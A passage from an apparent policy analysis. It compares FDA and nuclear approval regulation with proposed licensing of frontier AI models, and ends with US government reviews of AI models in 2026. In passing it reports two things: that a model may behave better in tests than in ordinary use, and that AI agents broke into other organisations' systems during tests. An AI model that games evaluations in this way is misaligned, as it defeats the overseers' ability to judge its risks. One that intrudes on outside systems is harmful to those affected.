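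A few very expensive drugs also distort the averages. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million. The assumed annual return to investors matters less. Wouters and colleagues used 10.5 per cent, according to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, and Mulcahy and colleagues used 8.1 per cent. Raising the 8.1 per cent to 11 per cent would increase the Mulcahy mean to $1.51 billion.

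None of these studies estimates what a company would save if the FDA did not exist. The $2.6 million for review is the easiest cost to attribute to the agency. The wait costs more. A company that has spent $129 million on a drug and could earn 11 per cent elsewhere loses about $20 million by waiting 16 months. But a company would do some of the testing anyway, to avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation. Even CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*, which is hostile to the FDA, says much clinical testing would happen without it. Mulcahy and colleagues also count trials of a drug for additional uses, which its first approval did not require.

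Even the cost of failures depends partly on the rules. If a company may sell a drug without showing that it works, a drug that would have failed in phase 2 can go on sale. The company avoids a failure, but patients pay for a useless medicine. About a third of the drugs that companies tested on people in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than a tenth after 1962. Stricter rules may have contributed to that drop, but so may better science and harder diseases.

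### Did the 1962 law reduce innovation?

American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. He estimated how the supply of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, then compared the number introduced in later years with what that relationship predicted.

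Peltzman also concluded that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs, which was under 10 per cent both before and after. He estimated the law's net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). His method, though, could not separate the law's effect from that of anything else that may have reduced the number of new drugs after 1962.

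There were several other possible explanations for the fall in new drugs. The FDA's commissioner argued that companies had already made the easier discoveries, and that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Advances in toxicology had made safety tests more expensive, and companies might have adopted these tests without being required to. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had made doctors and companies wary of new drugs, and that fewer would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

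Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific limits and the same fear after thalidomide, but Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963, did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law halved the productivity of research and so doubled the research cost of each new drug.

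Their statistical models showed a similar increase in cost, of 1.8 to 2.3 times. This was somewhat more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug over the decade, so most of the rise had other causes. Grabowski and colleagues also tested whether only unimportant drugs had disappeared. New drugs introduced in 1957–61 took 20 per cent of the market, but those introduced in 1967–71 took 5.5 per cent, which suggests that the losses included drugs many doctors would have prescribed.

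The British comparison is much better than Peltzman's forecast, but it has only two years of British figures from before 1962. Some of its errors make the American law look less harmful than it was. British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so American rules may have reduced their productivity too. When Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's, as one would expect if regulation reduced productivity.

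The United States already required safety review before 1962, so the doubling comes from comparing a stricter licensing system with a looser one and doesn't measure the effect of requiring a licence at all. The study also counts drugs without subtracting the harm they do, so a drug that would have injured thousands of people counts as lost innovation if the law kept it off the market.

Later research on review speed supports the older studies, though less firmly. Chorniy and Bailey examined drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found one fewer drug in development in a disease category for every three extra months of FDA review. The delay may not be the cause, because diseases that are hard to treat might have both slow reviews and few drugs. Since 2012, the FDA's "breakthrough" programme has given companies with especially promising drugs more guidance from senior staff. ITIF's *Streamlining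 Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports a study which found that the programme shortened development while maintaining safety.

The effect on innovation also depends on which manufacturers the rules help to enter the market. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), more manufacturers entered and prices fell after Congress renewed the programme for generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing medicines) in 2017. He calculates that easier entry for copies discourages companies from inventing drugs, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from reduced innovation.

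### Why did large firms do better?

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) again used British trends for comparison, this time to separate the FDA's effect on small firms from its effect on large ones. It found that smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines and apparently came out ahead, because they gained more sales from weaker competition than they lost. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would want this result, but the study does not show that any firm lobbied for it.

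Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically how an honest agency could still favour large firms. He imagines firms with equal political influence and equally good products. During a drug's trials the agency observes harm building up over time:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true rate of harm, t is time, z(t) is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. Random variation can make a dangerous drug look safe for a while, so the agency learns more about μ by waiting. Approving a bad drug would do lasting damage to the agency's reputation, even if it withdrew the drug quickly. The agency therefore approves a drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage and the value of waiting for more information.

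In this model, a firm that has submitted many drugs gets a faster decision because the agency already knows how carefully the firm works. This familiarity can help even a firm with a below-average safety record. The first drug for a disease is also approved faster, since patients with no treatment press hardest for approval, and large firms can often afford to be first. A delay that would bankrupt a start-up may be a minor expense for a company with other products to sell.

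*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these ideas on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry explained up to 70 per cent of large firms' advantage in approval times. The paper also tested for political influence, using measures such as lobbying budgets, and found no consistent support for it. This is evidence against capture, but lobbying budgets would miss informal influence. The paper also mentions research by Mary Olson suggesting that the large-firm advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s.

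Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) show in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* that early entrants can get faster approval either because firms have captured the regulator or because the first approval satisfies the patients who were demanding a treatment. Approval times alone are not enough to tell which happened.

The FDA regulates medical devices separately from drugs, and its review process puts the first maker of a new type of device at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of its type spent 7.2 months longer in review than later ones, which added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing it to market. Small firms were less likely to go first. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the FDA published clear guidelines, so part of the delay came from uncertainty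 about what the agency wanted.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) is the most direct test of the effect on entry. It studies what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device but not others. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from the strictest class, which generally requires clinical evidence, to a middle class, where a firm usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. An industry survey put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one.

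After such a change, the number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600 per cent. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions of new devices by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. These percentages are high because the starting point was low, at one new firm per device type every ten years. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, noted of an earlier version of the paper that newcomers supplied only about 30 per cent of the additional devices. Existing firms had also been waiting for easier rules.

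Still, this is good evidence that approval kept small firms out. Most of the newcomers were real start-ups. Of the 20 new makers of spinal implants that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary of another company, and larger firms bought only two of them over the next 13 years. The study covers established, lower-risk devices, so it cannot show what would happen if the FDA relaxed its rules for an entirely new technology.

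### How small drug companies get in

Despite the high cost of approval, most of the 47 companies behind the 63 drugs studied by Wouters and colleagues were small or mid-sized. A patent lets a small company own a discovery before it has a product to sell, and venture capitalists can pay for early trials in the hope of selling the company or its drug later. They invested about $24 billion in pharmaceuticals worldwide in 2024, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, while the industry itself invested well over $100 billion.

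A small company can also license its drug to a larger one for an upfront payment and further payments as the drug passes each stage. The larger firm then runs the later trials and often submits the application, so counting applications by sponsor can understate how many drugs small firms discovered.

A company's size matters most in the late stages of testing. Phase 3 alone costs an average of $89 million for a successful drug. The FDA can waive its application fee for a small company's first drug, but that saves only a few million dollars. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 largest spenders on research accounted for 81 per cent of patients' time in trials in 2019. These firms also spent about 27 per cent less than others on each month of a patient's time. A small company would therefore have a reason to sell its drug to a large one even if the FDA's paperwork cost nothing.

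So newcomers can still enter the drug industry, but approval has made them depend on companies that can pay for large trials, and those companies often end up controlling the drug's price and sale. The regulator may also make different errors for large and small firms. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) presents a model in which, when trials are short, the agency is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms. The pattern reverses when trials are long.

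### What do buyers get from approval?

Doctors cannot test new drugs themselves and have little reason to trust an unknown company. In a 2010 paper, Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued that approval gives buyers confidence and so encourages firms with good products to enter. If they are right, the trials that a start-up struggles to afford also allow it to sell to doctors who have never heard of it. Lebergott's point about thalidomide supports this, since under a weaker law frightened doctors might have avoided new drugs.

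Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh this benefit against the costs by comparing medical devices in Europe and the United States. American rules required more testing, which delayed devices but gave buyers valuable information about their quality. In their model, the American policy was roughly optimal. Their evidence comes from high-risk heart devices, for which a mistake can be fatal and information is very valuable.

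Rogers reached a different conclusion about older and safer products. When the FDA moved devices such as ventilator tubing from the middle regulatory class to the lightest, which generally requires no review before sale, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71 per cent. He attributes the fall mainly to lawsuits, because firms lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance and so had more reason to make their devices safe. When devices left the strictest class, the effect on safety was unclear, and hospitalisations may have risen. Rogers estimates that moving a device type out of the strictest class no longer makes it riskier once it has been in use for about 30 years, by which time firms and regulators know how it tends to fail.

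The improvement in safety was also weaker among small firms. A company with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying for the injuries it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. Rogers suggests the government could require such firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' products.

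## How far do the two precedents carry over to AI?

Approval regulation is easier to apply to the companies that build frontier models than to the models, because a government can easily find the leading developers but cannot yet define or test a model as reliably as the FDA can define and test a drug. The findings about cost carry over poorly, because AI models go out of date much faster than reactors or drugs, and development budgets vary so widely that the same approval cost could stop one developer and barely affect another.

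### Does AI meet the conditions for approval?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list six conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and ask how well frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether the benefits of the FDA's system outweigh its drawbacks.

A regulator needs a product it can define. A drug is a molecule with a fixed formula, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Developers and customers can change an AI model after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either change may make it more dangerous. When Anthropic's Claude Fable came back from a suspension in the summer of 2026, it had new safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute. A licensing agency would have had to decide whether it was still the same product.

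A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. An abandoned drug compound can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission for large training runs as well, a requirement that would be closer to the NRC's construction permit than to the FDA's approval.

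A licensing regulator needs to know which firms to watch, and in AI it largely can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several Chinese companies are also developing frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies that adapt other developers' models are harder to track. They may change a model's risks without the expertise or inside information to test it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download and alter them.

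The precedents fit AI worst in measuring risk. The FDA knows that many drugs harm the liver, how to detect the damage, and how many patients it needs to estimate how often it happens. Nobody can yet list the harms an advanced AI model might cause, let alone give each a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model may learn to behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

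Cybersecurity is a partial exception. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, which gives a regulator a fairly objective test. But this test measures only what a model can do, and a regulator would also need to know how likely people are to misuse it and how well its safeguards would stop them. Testing can also endanger outsiders who, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

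The regulator must also be able to see that a company has done the required tests. Drug companies have to register a compound before they try it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. Even so, five years after the FDA approved its 2008 drugs, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. AI developers do much of their testing in private and keep inconsistent records. That may be starting to change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

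Licensing works better when development is hard to hide. Reactors are difficult to build in secret, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug. The largest AI training runs are fairly visible too, because they need data centres whose owners could report them. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and a developer in another country can ignore an American licensing requirement. Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines.

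### Does approval need a concentrated industry?

The last condition is an industry with few enough firms to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, though they acknowledge nobody has proved this. Large companies tend to have compliance departments that produce the records a regulator needs, and a few of them are easier to watch, as Altman told the Senate in 2023.

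If governments find concentrated industries easier to license, licensed industries will tend to have few firms even if the licences keep nobody out. A small number of firms in a licensed industry is therefore weak evidence that licensing caused the concentration. Thomas and Rogers followed industries through a change in the rules, so their studies are better evidence that strict approval hurts small firms.

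The dependence could also make matters worse. If frontier models became cheap to build and hundreds of companies entered the market, a licensing agency would struggle to monitor them all. Making entry harder would be an easy way to regain control, and the agency could want to do this even if the industry had not captured it.

### Why would the same cost do different damage?

The following comparison is based on how the three markets work, not on a study. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a gas plant, so a company selling it in a competitive market can't charge more to recover the cost of licensing the reactor. If approval would push the cost of the electricity above the market price, the company doesn't build. A utility with a local monopoly may be able to pass the cost on to its customers.

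Because drug companies have patents and insurers pay much of the bill, a company can charge far more than a drug costs to make. A drug may therefore remain profitable despite an approval cost that would stop a reactor from being built. Approval costs raise drug prices indirectly. Once a company has spent the money, it charges whatever the market will bear, but high approval costs discourage other companies from developing competing drugs, and less competition means higher prices. These costs may also keep drugs with few potential buyers from reaching the market.

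An AI developer's lead over its rivals lasts much less time than a patent. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on one broad index of capabilities, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what developers can charge for routine work. A developer could still pass some of its approval costs on to customers who need the best model, but only until a rival catches up. Most of a model's commercial return comes soon after its release, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), so delay could hurt a leading developer more than the fee.

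A delay in review hurts a developer most when its rivals are exempt or get a faster decision. If every leading model spends a month in review, each one reaches the market later but also stays competitive for longer.

### What would approval add to the cost of entry?

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the developer matters. A firm enters the market if:

expected profit > development cost + approval cost + cost of delay

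Expected profit means what the model would earn over its life, after running costs but before the three costs on the right. The example uses two approval costs. The lower one, $50 million, is close to the average NRC fee for certifying a reactor design. The higher one, $1 billion, is Hinton's figure for satisfying the FDA. It is deliberately extreme, because it covers the full cost of developing a drug, not just of getting it approved.

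Development budgets of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion cover a wide range of developers. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) put the cost of training the most capable models then at over $100 million, and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Those figures are two years old, but if the trend has held, training a frontier model now costs close to the middle budget of $1 billion.

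Suppose a model earns its profit evenly over ten months, the low end of Chilson's estimate of how long models stay current, and then a better one replaces it. A 30-day review removes about a tenth of that profit. To break even, the firm must expect a full ten months' profit to be about 11% above its development and approval costs.

| Development budget | Profit needed with no review | With $50 million approval and 30-day delay | With $1 billion approval and 30-day delay |
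|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $167 million (67% more) | $1.22 billion (12 times as much) |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1.17 billion (17% more) | $2.22 billion (122% more) |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $11.17 billion (12% more) | $12.22 billion (22% more) |

The $1 billion approval would keep out almost any firm with a $100 million budget, but a firm spending $10 billion could probably absorb it. The large firm has more to fear from the delay, since at break-even a month's wait costs it about $1.1 billion, more than 20 times the cost of the cheaper approval. Large developers therefore have more reason to press for fast reviews, and small ones for cheap tests.

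The result depends on how profit is spread over time. If profit arrived evenly over 15 months, a 30-day delay would cost the developer about 7 per cent of it. If profit halved every three months, the developer would lose the first month's profit, about a fifth of the total. The example also leaves out the risk of refusal and counts all testing as a cost of approval.

### Could the rules spare small developers?

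Salvador would require certification only for models whose training uses more than some large amount of computing power. The plan follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission before training began, then agree a list of requirements with the regulator, and finally run experiments to show that the finished model met them. A high enough threshold would exempt the $100 million developer in the example. A threshold based on spending would have much the same effect.

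Thresholds go out of date, however. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match today's leading model with an eighth of the computing power. The regulator would have to either lower the threshold, which would subject smaller firms to review, or let equally capable models go unreviewed. Salvador lists this among the plan's main challenges, along with keeping the regulatory burden low enough to preserve innovation. A threshold can also be wrong from the start. When Salvador wrote, no model had reached the level at which a 2023 executive order required developers to report their training runs.

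The other common objection is that licences would be hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2023 paper by Guha and colleagues, which found that even lighter rules such as registration and reporting have problems with feasibility and adaptability. They also cite it to argue that little besides cybersecurity and intellectual property law stops other people from using a model unsafely. An exemption for small firms doesn't address this, because a small firm can run a stolen or downloaded model that it couldn't have afforded to train.

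*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large AI developers as companies, whatever models they release. A regulator would no longer have to decide whether each altered model was a new product, but the rules would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Lower fees would not reduce the cost of the required experiments, which Carpenter and Ezell identify as the main cost of approval. Public testing would help a small developer more, because the government would pay for the staff and equipment. It would also give the regulator results that the company had not produced itself.

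### What happened when the government reviewed models in 2026?

The United States has already tried something close to licensing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that would get it before the public. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

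An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the assumptions of the entry example, 90 days would cost a developer about 30 per cent of its profit and 14 days about 5 per cent. The public can wait longer than the official limit, because general release normally comes after trusted partners have had access, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026). They also found no penalty in the order for a developer that refused to take part.

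The government soon showed it had other ways to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to apply that it shut both models down. Fable became publicly available again some weeks later, after private talks with the White House.

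OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). The limited preview began on 26 June, and the administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. Those 12 days would be about 4 per cent of a ten-month commercial life, but OpenAI could not have known in advance how long it would wait. A White House official later denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

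In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls this de facto licensing. He says the administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model, all without authority from Congress. No law requires a developer to get the government's agreement before releasing a model, so this is not licensing in the strict sense. But OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

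Conner mainly fears favouritism, since a president could block one company's model and let a competitor release its own. Adam Thierer raised a similar concern about "politically unfavored actors" in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell describe the same kind of leverage in the drug industry, where companies try to impress the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. Such leverage gives companies a reason to test carefully when standards are published, but may give them a reason to please the president when standards are secret.

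The Cato Institute argues that the informal system is worse than an FDA-style process, which it also opposes. An agency acting under a law passed by Congress would have to judge specific risks on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had none of these protections, and the government justified its controls with verbal evidence instead of a report from experts. Cato is persuasive about fairness and predictability, but formal approval could be much slower, since the FDA's average drug review lasts longer than many AI models stay current.

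An article in Just Security proposes keeping the order's cybersecurity test but making the review compulsory, because a voluntary system can't bind a reckless developer or one that stops cooperating. The article appeared before the government acted against Anthropic. That action showed that officials could coerce a developer without a licensing law, which weakens the claim that the voluntary system had no force but is also a reason to define that power in law. Even a binding American review would do little to restrain a foreign developer that published its model's weights abroad.

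There is less evidence about how the reviews affected small developers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shown the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right called for the framework's release, arguing that secrecy entrenched the largest companies. A newcomer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't study the rules while deciding what to build.

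The planned exemption for open-weight models, however, would spare many cheaper competitors the delay that the leading companies face. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the framework. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that restricting open models would leave the market to a few large companies with closed models, though all three have commercial reasons to want open models to spread. A small developer that keeps its weights private would not benefit from the exemption. This evidence does not show whether the reviews have stopped anyone from entering the market.

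The system was still changing at the end of 2026. In October the White House set up a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and it may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body would give incumbents a direct way to raise their rivals' costs. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model could be released.
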